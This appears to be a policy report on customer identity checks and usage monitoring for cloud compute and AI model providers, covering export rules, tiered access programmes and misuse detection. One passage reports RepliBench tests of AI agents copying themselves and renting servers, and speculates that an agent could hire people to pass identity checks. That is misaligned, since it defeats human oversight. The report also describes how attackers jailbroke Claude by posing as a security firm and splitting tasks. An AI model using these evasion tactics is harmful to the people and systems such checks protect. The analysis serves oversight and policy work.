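The provider knows the exact number of chips and hours because it charges for them, but it may have to guess the utilisation. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, the total could be anywhere from 0.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The number format is also uncertain, and the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. An error of this size hardly matters for a customer at 1 percent of the threshold, but it can determine whether the provider has to report a customer near the threshold.

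A regulator could tell providers to assume full utilisation so that they don't have to estimate it. Customers who ran at 40 percent would then trigger a report after 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well before the nominal threshold. Some customers would complain about early reports, but a provider could no longer miss a large run by assuming too low a utilisation.

The count also depends on the provider being honest. An auditor could test this by comparing the chips a provider has installed with the hours it has accounted for. A provider with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it records 30 million as sold and 3 million as idle, another 3 million are unexplained. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the missing hours amount to about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or four months of work for 1,000 chips. This kind of audit needs a reliable inventory of chips but no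 customer data. The inventory must include the chips the provider uses itself, because the provider could otherwise hide a customer's work among its own.

### Why the meter misses misuse

Suppose someone rents chips to misuse an open-weight model rather than to train one, and generates one billion tokens, perhaps to write fraudulent messages or search software for weaknesses. At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, so the whole campaign takes about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

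At the same speed as before, this takes about 140 chip-hours, or under 18 hours on one server with eight chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost around $420. Reaching the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would take 500,000 such campaigns.

The estimate is somewhat too low, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. At 5 percent utilisation the campaign would take about 1,100 chip-hours. The 1,000-chip customer in the earlier example uses 720,000 chip-hours in a month and is still far below the threshold. If a regulator lowered the threshold enough to catch the campaign, providers would have to report practically everyone who rents a server for a day.

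Identity records can still help when usage monitoring can't. If investigators trace an attack to a rented server, they will want to know who rented it, even if the customer spent very little. A scheme for tracing attackers therefore can't exempt small customers, although a scheme for monitoring the development of powerful models can.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department's draft rule was meant to serve both aims. A 2021 order had called for identity checks, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, added reports on foreign customers who train highly capable models. Heim and colleagues saw this as the beginning of the record-keeper role and wanted to extend it to American customers who use computing power on the scale of the most advanced models, since a dangerous model could just as easily come from an American company.

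Limiting the duty to foreign customers may still subject Americans to checks, because a provider can't know who is foreign without checking. If the provider accepts customers' own claims, a foreign hacker can easily avoid the check by giving a false US address. Otherwise, the provider has to verify every customer at least enough to establish nationality.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order didn't depend on it, but the Commerce Department appears never to have finalized its draft rule. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that companies needed legal clarity to make such reports, which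 suggests that no mandatory scheme was in place.

### Customer checks through chip sales

The US government has meanwhile introduced KYC requirements through its chip export licences. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the government reviews applications to sell certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that the company that finally receives the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote use. That company is in China, so American officials have limited means of checking its compliance and can mainly respond to violations by refusing it further shipments.

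The November 2026 rule applies the same idea to data centres in the rest of the world. It took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

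The exporter carries the main burden. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to show it to the government. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives an exporter in California a strong reason to demand good records from a data centre in Malaysia, over which American inspectors have little direct power. A data centre with poor records could therefore lose its supply of chips even if it has never served a Chinese customer.

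The duty continues after delivery. According to National Law Review, a foreign data centre that later begins to provide the restricted access needs authorisation even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

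### A limit on capacity instead of a running total

The November rule measures the processing capacity available to covered companies at a given time, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures accumulated operations. The rule's unit is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the TPP stays the same, which removes the uncertainty about number formats.

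The limit is 12 million TPP. National Law Review converts this to 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would take a little over a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule therefore applies far below the scale at which developers train the largest models. Its text refers to running advanced models as well as training them, and a business with 758 H100s could run a model for many users.

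A capacity limit is easier to apply because the data centre doesn't have to estimate utilisation, wait for a total to build up or decide whether a job is training. The exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is harder to apply. A covered customer qualifies only if its computing serves that purpose exclusively and the system doesn't generate new content. Metadata alone probably couldn't distinguish a recommender from a language model running on the same chips, so the data centre will often have to rely on the customer's declaration or look inside the customer's software.

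The limit applies to all covered companies together at one data centre, or at "linked" data centres that work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the government would count those sites together. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators could stay below the limit at each one, and none of the operators would know about the others.

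Indirect customers are even harder to check. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the control extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a covered company, or provides models to one. If a data centre buys chips and rents them to an inference provider, the chip seller may therefore have to ask about the inference provider's clients. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers share resources, that work moves between facilities and that intermediaries can hide who ultimately benefits. For example, if an inference provider served all its customers from a shared pool of 10,000 H100s and officials counted the pool in proportion to use, it would pass the limit once covered companies accounted for about 7.6 percent of the work. The provider could calculate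 that share only if it knew who owned its business customers.

BIS also claims that a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China has always covered data centres where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review says the reading will surprise many companies. Sellers are nevertheless responding to it, or to the pressure behind it. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which relays a CNBC report, says that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

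The rule has a large gap. It covers exports, so it doesn't apply to chips in US data centres, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company can trigger the licence requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not by renting them in Virginia. The January 2024 draft would have required checks on the company renting in Virginia. The two efforts have left customer checks stricter abroad than in the United States, although other restrictions, such as sanctions on named companies, still apply to American clouds.

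### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule may also lack a firm legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS works, deals with the movement of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale recalls earlier official advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS itself had pressed for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company that loses business because of the rule could cite both the earlier advice and BIS's push for the statute in court.

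The Act would give BIS power to control remote access to items on its lists, but wouldn't itself prohibit anything. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that BIS would have to choose the countries, chips and uses in later regulations. In the version Freshfields describes, the provider must have been at least negligent about the remote access, so ignorance would excuse a provider only if it had taken reasonable care. That would make a documented KYC check valuable even if no regulation explicitly required one.

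The House passed its bill in January 2026. The Senate has a narrower bill, and the two differ over which services count as "cloud". The debate relies on three categories from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents the machines and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider also manages the software on which the customer builds or runs its programs. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished product, such as a chatbot.

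*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises the Senate bill for covering only infrastructure. A Chinese developer barred from renting bare chips could train the same model on the same chips through a managed service. The institute wants the bill to cover platforms too, including managed services on which customers train, adjust or operate AI models. This seems right for training, because the limit wouldn't last long if a provider could escape it by managing the customer's software as well as renting out the hardware.

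The House text appears to cover finished software as well. That would change the purpose of the law, because BIS could then decide who may use American AI models at all. The institute describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter didn't make clear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export. Anthropic shut off access, apparently assuming that it did. The institute doesn't completely oppose covering software, and thinks Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not do, so that officials rely less on powers designed for something else.

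A company that offers an open-weight model through an API, lets customers adjust it with their own data and runs the result for them might count as either a platform or finished software. If it is a platform, the institute's amendment would extend a law meant for companies that rent out chips to many inference providers, which would have to find out which of their customers were foreign and who owned them. Congress could avoid some of this by adding a capacity threshold for each customer, but neither the category names nor the institute's proposed wording includes one.

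The institute calculates that if Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest, renting raises their total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent. Nobody outside the data centres can easily confirm the rental figure without the customer records that the Act is meant to encourage.

The bill still hadn't cleared the Senate in mid-November 2026, ABP Live reports. An earlier version, introduced in September 2024, had stalled there too. In July, Freshfields thought the new one had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Holland & Knight expects this Congress to adjourn before Christmas (*Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next*, 2026). If the two chambers don't agree on a text before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The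 November rule would stay in force, with its legal basis still in doubt.

### When the customer is an AI agent

All these checks are designed for applicants who are people or companies. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI agents could copy themselves and obtain the resources to keep running. The models could rent servers from cloud providers but struggled to pass KYC checks. The tests used models from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the result is poor evidence of what current agents can do.

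Even at the time, the result provided little evidence about what an agent with money could do. Such an agent could pay someone to hold their passport up to the camera, as criminals already do to open bank accounts, and the provider would then have verified a real person who wasn't the one using the service. Checking that the customer is a real legal entity wouldn't help either if the agent hired someone to register a company.

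A provider could make this harder by asking for a fresh check when an account's use changes sharply. If an account that has rented eight chips for a year suddenly asked for 800, the provider could call the registered owner on a number it already had and wait for a person to confirm. The call would also catch an agent misusing its owner's account. Some honest businesses let software add servers automatically when demand rises, and they would resent the delay. The provider could agree on a ceiling with them in advance and call only when a request exceeded it.

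## Identity checks at companies that serve AI models

An inference provider may know a user only by an email address, even though it handles every prompt they send. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that people can open a ChatGPT account without confirming a phone number, but developers must confirm one before creating their first API key. Paying customers also provide a card number. Someone who loses an account can get a new email address in a minute and a new phone number for very little money, so a provider must ask for more information if it wants to know who its customers are.

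### Whom to check, and when

A provider could ask every user for identification, including the many who only want help with emails and homework. The research firm Forrester thinks this is excessive. Its *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* accepts document checks for risky, high-value uses, as in banking, but compares simple chatbot questions to web searches, which require no identification.

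Checking only the accounts that monitoring software has flagged costs far less than checking every customer. But someone who needs only one dangerous answer may get it before the check. Honest customers whom the software flags by mistake must also go through the check.

A provider can avoid the delay by checking people's identities when they request a sensitive capability, before granting access. It then needs a way to withhold that capability from everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI do this mainly with classifiers, programs that scan requests and block certain kinds. Both companies check people who request sensitive capabilities and occasionally check ordinary accounts too.

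Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, for identification in April 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that suspicious activity triggered the checks. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists broader triggers: access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety or compliance measures. Vague triggers are harder for misusers to avoid, but they leave honest customers unsure why they were selected.

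Anthropic then wrote the practice into its privacy policy, published on 8 June and effective from 8 July, according to The State of AI's *Anthropic Wants Some Claude Users to Prove Who They Are* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the policy allows the company to collect facial geometry templates, which are measurements that let software compare faces. The change applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, because separate terms cover businesses and developers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic denied any link to the US government's June restrictions on foreign nationals, and that one of its engineers said the update would affect only "a small subset of users".

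### What the customer has to show

Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to run its checks. In a typical remote check, the customer photographs an identity document with a phone. Software reads the text, looks for signs of forgery and confirms that the document hasn't expired. The customer may then have to take a live selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. If the faces are similar enough, the customer passes.

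The table compares the published rules in Anthropic's help page, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Certain capabilities, integrity checks, safety and compliance | Certain products, models and programmes | Suspicious billing activity |
| Evidence from a person | Physical photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Physical photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Scan or photo of an ID, plus a payment card or bank statement |
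| Evidence from a business | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the applicant's ID | Legal name, address and official documents; a tax or registration number and proof of authority if requested | The account administrator's ID |
| If the check fails | Several attempts, then a help form | Retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers one | Possible suspension if the documents don't arrive in time |

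Google's check has the narrower purpose of testing whether the customer owns the payment method. This helps guard against stolen cards, but Google learns little about what the customer will do with a model. A delay in verification can still stop a customer's work. Prepmind_AI asked for help on Google's developer forum on the day of a launch deadline, in a thread titled *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending*. The reply confirmed that prepaid credits don't work while verification is pending.

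OpenAI introduced its check for organisations in April 2025 as a condition for using its more advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation. This prevents one accomplice from verifying many accounts, but it could also inconvenience a consultant who sets up accounts for several clients. Ordinary users may also have to prove that they are eligible to use the service, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

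### Refusals and appeals

Anthropic's staff can look at the records Persona holds when reviewing an appeal. Customers with banned accounts use a separate appeal form. An earlier version of Anthropic's page listed four grounds for a ban after verification, including being under 18 and having opened the account from an unsupported location. A passport shows the customer's age, so Anthropic could check a 17-year-old for suspected fraud and ban them for being under 18. The earlier version also required people to log in to the banned account to appeal. Neither version sets a deadline for Anthropic's decision.

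OpenAI gives customers less room to challenge verification results. It says nobody can manually override them, and it won't give details of individual decisions. In a thread on its community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a customer complained of passing Persona's check but failing to get into OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The reply said the programme didn't allow retries or appeals. OpenAI's troubleshooting page now says some applicants may get another attempt, but support staff still can't change or explain the result.

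Detailed explanations of why a check failed would help forgers improve their documents. But applicants need to know if their photo was blurred, and a provider could tell them which stage failed without revealing how it detects forgeries. Checks can also fail because of the provider's mistakes. OpenAI's troubleshooting page describes a technical fault in its verification process, after which the company removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and told their owners to reapply, but did not promise to restore access.

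An unexplained refusal does less damage when it denies the customer only an extra capability. Both companies let people who fail to qualify for their special programmes keep the access they already have.

### Access by tier

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with an automated identity check, then added tiers for people who could show they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from 10 August, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its own programme with three tiers, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

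| Level | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | General models with cyber safeguards | General models with standard safeguards | Email address, sometimes a phone number or card |
| Verified defenders | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue | Identity or business verification, description of the work |
| Vetted attack testers | Red Team Access, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red | An organisation's record, staff and security |
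| Most restricted | Specialized Access, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected Red organisations | Separate approval |

Customers at the ordinary level can still use the models to review their own code and fix known weaknesses. Verified defenders can also analyse malware and confirm that a suspected weakness is real. The next level covers penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

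An individual can get Anthropic's Defense Access by passing the identity check, describing the work and accepting the terms. Anthropic aims to decide in two days. OpenAI asks individuals for more. According to its overview of Daybreak, they need a paid plan and a physical security key (a small device that proves the right person is signing in) before they can start the identity check. They must also be at least 18, and OpenAI can refuse them even if they pass. Those accepted get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but ordinarily not from the more powerful GPT-6 Astra.

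Neither company accepts individual applications for the higher tiers. Anthropic asks an in-house testing team for proof of its organisation's security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its competence, for example through professional certifications or a redacted report. A small testing firm without public accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and supplies evidence of recent work.

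The one-year rule deals with a weakness of ordinary business verification, which a criminal can pass by registering a new company. It doesn't stop someone from buying an old company, but the buyer would still need the testers and the work history.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. According to an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic decides whether to turn an organisation away partly by considering whether a government could compel it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

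Google runs a comparable scheme for organisations such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google checks applicants' security history and record of ethical operations. Approved organisations may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how employees use it.

### Approval for biology

One of OpenAI's two routes for biological work gives vetted organisations access to its general models for life sciences. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant's research to fit its institution's mission. The organisation also attests that it has controls against misuse by its own staff, including regular reviews of who has access, and it must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

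The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for biology. Its first customers in April 2026 included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, with closer monitoring. Research gives access to the stronger GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires a separate review. The head of a laboratory at an American university can apply through an academic plan, but approval doesn't extend to other laboratories just because they use the same university's email addresses.

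### Customers who come through another company

Vetting would achieve little if an approved customer could let strangers use its access. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders, although it has a separate programme for partners. Anthropic allows some work for outside clients after a further approval. For example, a security firm's own staff may use Claude for a client, as long as the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic then doesn't have to identify the client's employees, because they never use the model.

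Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft create an Anthropic account and link it to their cloud account, so Anthropic can verify them even though the cloud company bills them. This partly solves the problem of providers not knowing their customers' customers, but it requires the cloud company's cooperation. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of safety alerts, which Anthropic normally requires, so only customers with an exemption can use the programme there.

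### The same words from a tester and a criminal

A hospital's security tester and a criminal might ask a model, in the same words, for a program that exploits a weakness in the hospital's patient database. A classifier that uses only the prompt has to allow both requests or block both.

The problem already affects defenders. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, examined a worm that searched computers for files belonging to Claude Code. Its writer asked Claude Code which files the worm searched, how it encoded stolen credentials and where it sent them. Claude Code refused and linked to the Cyber Verification Program. A defender would naturally ask this, but a criminal who wanted to copy the worm could ask it too.

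The hospital's confirmation that a tester works there and has permission to attack the database can help a provider tell the tester from a criminal. A passport alone wouldn't do this, since criminals have passports too. Identity verification links the hospital's confirmation to the person using the model.

An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose 950 defenders and 50 criminals ask for such a program. If a vetted tier admits 80 percent of the defenders and 10 percent of the criminals, it helps 760 defenders and five criminals. The criminals' share of those helped falls from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent. If borrowed identities let 40 percent of the criminals in, 20 get help and their share is about 2.6 percent.

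Whether the tier improves security depends on what the provider would otherwise do. It denies help to 45 criminals in the first case if the provider would otherwise help everyone. A provider that would otherwise refuse everyone ends up helping 760 defenders and five criminals. Those five also face fewer refusals once approved, so a provider has good reason to watch approved accounts closely. Anthropic normally requires customers in its programme to let it retain their data for this purpose.

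Verifying a customer's identity doesn't show what they intend to do. An approved tester may attack a system without permission, out of curiosity or for money, and the provider can't tell from the prompt whether the system's owner agreed. Both companies rely partly on customers' promises that they have authorisation. If a customer breaks that promise, verification at least gives investigators a name.

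### Bans and borrowed identities

A ban is more effective when the customer can't easily open another account. Suppose, using invented prices, that a new email address and phone number cost $2 together, while the use of a stranger's identity costs $150. Someone who loses 20 accounts a year would spend $40 without identity checks and $3,000 with them. A company that used 500 accounts to copy a model by distillation would spend $1,000 without checks and $75,000 with them. The added cost would probably stop many amateurs, but it wouldn't stop a company that expects to save millions by copying the model.

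To enforce a ban, a provider has to recognise a banned customer who signs up again. Matching document numbers is simple, but it misses people who use a second passport or a renewed one. Comparing faces catches more of them but can also match the wrong people. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, searching 10 million customers would produce about ten false matches for each new applicant.

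Selfies help against stolen documents because the thief usually doesn't look like the victim. An attacker may try wearing a mask or replacing the camera's video with a synthetic one. Anthropic's earlier instructions allowed a computer's camera, while the current ones ask for a phone. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but replacing the video is generally easier on a computer than on a phone.

A willing accomplice can pass both checks and then hand the account to a buyer. Physical security keys protect honest customers from account theft, but an accomplice can hand over the key too. Requiring a key still makes it harder to share one account among many people, because the buyer needs the physical key.

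### Errors in document and selfie checks

Anthropic and OpenAI don't say on their help pages how often their checks reject genuine customers or accept impostors. Tests of similar products suggest that error rates can be high. *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,991 people. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5 percent of genuine users (plus or minus 4.5 percentage points) and performed similarly across demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. A provider therefore can't assume that the product it buys works equally well for everyone, though the study isn't evidence about Persona in particular.

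At a 10 percent failure rate, a provider that checked 100,000 genuine customers would reject 10,000 on the first attempt. If half of those who retried failed each time, because of a worn document or a poor camera, 2,500 would still be locked out after three attempts.

Face-matching software can also wrongly accept a stranger, an error it has historically made more often for some groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when they were Asian or African American than when they were white. Newer programs are more accurate, but any such difference makes people in the affected group easier to impersonate and more likely to be mistaken for a banned customer when a company searches for one.

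If a provider lowers the required similarity between the selfie and the photo on the document, fewer genuine customers will fail, but more impostors will pass. It could set a lenient threshold for ordinary accounts and a strict one for access to dangerous capabilities, and have a person review narrow failures.

### People who can't pass

Some people have no identity document to photograph. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people, mostly in poorer countries, had no official proof of identity. Many others have a document that the provider won't accept. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a new licence after moving house may fail the check unless they also have a passport. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which helps immigrants whose passports have expired.

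Applicants with the right document can still be ineligible. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it limits its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind to American universities. Independent researchers can't apply for OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest cyber tools. A new security firm may have to wait a year to meet Anthropic's conditions for small firms.

Tiered access limits this harm, because a person without a passport can still use an ordinary chatbot. Providers could reduce it further by accepting other evidence for the middle tier, such as a university vouching for a researcher or an established open-source project vouching for one of its maintainers. Either could make a mistake or lie, so the provider would have to record who vouched for whom and stop trusting institutions whose nominees misused their access.

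## Monitoring what customers do and reporting suspicious use

Because an identity check doesn't reveal a customer's intentions, inference providers also monitor how customers use their models. Testing a model before release can't replace this monitoring. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers can't foresee everything customers will build, and they recommend more work on monitoring after release.

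### From a token count to a police report

If a criminal opens a developer account and uses a coding model to break into companies and demand ransoms, the earliest trace is in the provider's billing records. These records count the tokens in each request and answer and, for some models, the tokens used for reasoning. Ansari found such records at all four providers he examined: Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The counts don't reveal what the criminal asked for, but requests that arrive several times a second, all night, suggest that a program is running the account, and a sudden jump in volume may justify a closer look.

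Providers use the same counts to cap each account's usage. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest tier 30,000 input tokens a minute, and those on its fourth tier up to 10 million. Someone would need more than 300 lowest-tier accounts to send as much text as one fourth-tier customer with the highest limit.

Classifiers then read the prompt, and often the answer, and estimate how likely the text is to break the provider's rules. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can block the answer, raise an alert or both. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also wrongly flags more honest customers. To save money, a provider can run a small, fast classifier on everything and a slower, more accurate one on whatever the fast one flags.

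A single message is often not enough to identify misuse. If a criminal splits an attack into dozens of requests that an honest administrator might also make, a classifier has to analyze the whole conversation, or several conversations together, to detect the attack.

Providers also differ in how much of this filtering they leave to application builders. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that builders configure themselves, while Google lets them choose how strictly to block four categories of harm and keeps a few filters that nobody can switch off. OpenAI offers a free classifier that builders can call before or after the main request. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers. OpenAI and Google also keep logs to look for abuse, so they don't rely only on builders' filters. A law that required only "output filtering" might still let a provider leave the filtering to the builder,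 who is the criminal in this example.

Once an account looks suspicious, the provider searches for others that belong to the same person or group, because banning only one would leave the rest running. Linked accounts may share a payment card, a phone number, a device or a network address, or they may send nearly identical prompts at the same hours. Each clue is weak by itself, since thousands of students may share one university's network address.

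A human reviewer then reads the flagged conversations and decides whether the customer is a criminal, a security tester or a novelist. Review is slow and expensive, and it is the most intrusive part of the process because a stranger reads what the customer wrote.

If the reviewer finds misuse, the provider can slow the account down, suspend it or close it permanently. Closing it quickly limits the damage but also warns the criminal and stops the provider from seeing what they are doing. Watching for a few more days might reveal who the victims are, but risks letting the criminal harm more of them. The provider can also warn the victims and report the case to the police or a security agency.

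### What "deployable" means

Ansari finds that 15 of 20 governance mechanisms already have a commercial basis. He calls a mechanism "currently deployable" when at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production, which doesn't mean that the mechanism is ready for a regulator to use. Account identification gets this rating, for example, because providers authenticate accounts and keep logs that they can trace to a customer, though Ansari notes that this isn't full KYC. The other ratings are "near-term", for technology that needs two or three more years of work, "requires R&D", for five to ten years, and "speculative".

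He then separately assesses how well each mechanism would stand up to twelve kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of skill and resources with four roles: the model's developer, the company running it, the user, and someone who retrains it. The table lists the mechanisms closest to the monitoring process and how many of the twelve adversaries each can handle.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
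|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Currently deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Account identity and request logs | Currently deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Output filtering | Currently deployable | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rate limits | Currently deployable | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Suspension and shutdown | Currently deployable | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifying work from a model's internal activity | Near-term | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

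Output filtering is adequate only against an unskilled user and an unskilled company running the model. Of the twenty mechanisms, thirteen are adequate against an unskilled user, six against a moderately skilled one and three against a user with a state's resources. When a state runs the model on its own machines, seventeen are inadequate and the other three offer partial protection.

Ansari rates output filtering much lower when customers retrain a model, because retraining can remove the model's tendency to refuse. But he acknowledges that a separate classifier on the provider's servers can still work after retraining, and that the provider can still suspend the account. A regulator concerned about retrained models should therefore require checks that run outside the model.

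The ratings are judgements based on published research and companies' documentation, and Ansari didn't test the filters by attacking them. A second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The usual measure of agreement is 0.74 or 0.53, depending on how one weights near misses, and seven items are too few to tell whether agreement was "substantial" or "moderate". One "deployable" rating also relied partly on an OpenAI evaluation platform that the company had scheduled to close on 30 November 2026.

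None of the twenty mechanisms is dedicated to linking related accounts or to human review of alerts, which is a larger gap for anyone designing a monitoring scheme. Both tasks depend more on staff and judgement than on a product that a provider can list in its documentation, so they are hard to rate in this way and easy for a regulator to overlook.

### What providers have caught, and when

The best-known case of detected misuse is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Goemans and colleagues cite, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and told the victims and the authorities. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

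The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm, and they had divided the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks. A classifier that judged each message separately would have flagged little. Anthropic published few technical details, and some outside security specialists complained that they could not check the account or look for traces of the same attackers elsewhere.

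In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to detect similar activity, but the criminal had already stolen the data. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Most of them used its models to speed up familiar work such as propaganda and scams.

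The providers chose which of these cases to publish. They have good reason to publicise operations they stopped and can't describe ones they never noticed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from their reports. The reports also rarely include how many honest customers were banned by mistake. They do provide fairly convincing evidence that detection tends to come late. If victims had already lost data in the cases providers chose to publish, the unpublished cases are unlikely to have gone better.

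Late detection can still be useful. It stopped the espionage campaign before the attackers had worked through their target list, and the warnings gave victims a chance to lock them out. People designing a scheme that relies on monitoring should count those benefits, but they shouldn't assume the provider will step in before the first break-in.

### Why most alerts are false

Misuse is rare, and even an accurate system that searches for something rare will mostly find something else. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is malicious. The provider detects 90 percent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. The share of its alerts that are correct is:

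correct share = (malicious share × detection rate) ÷ (malicious share × detection rate + honest share × false-alarm rate)

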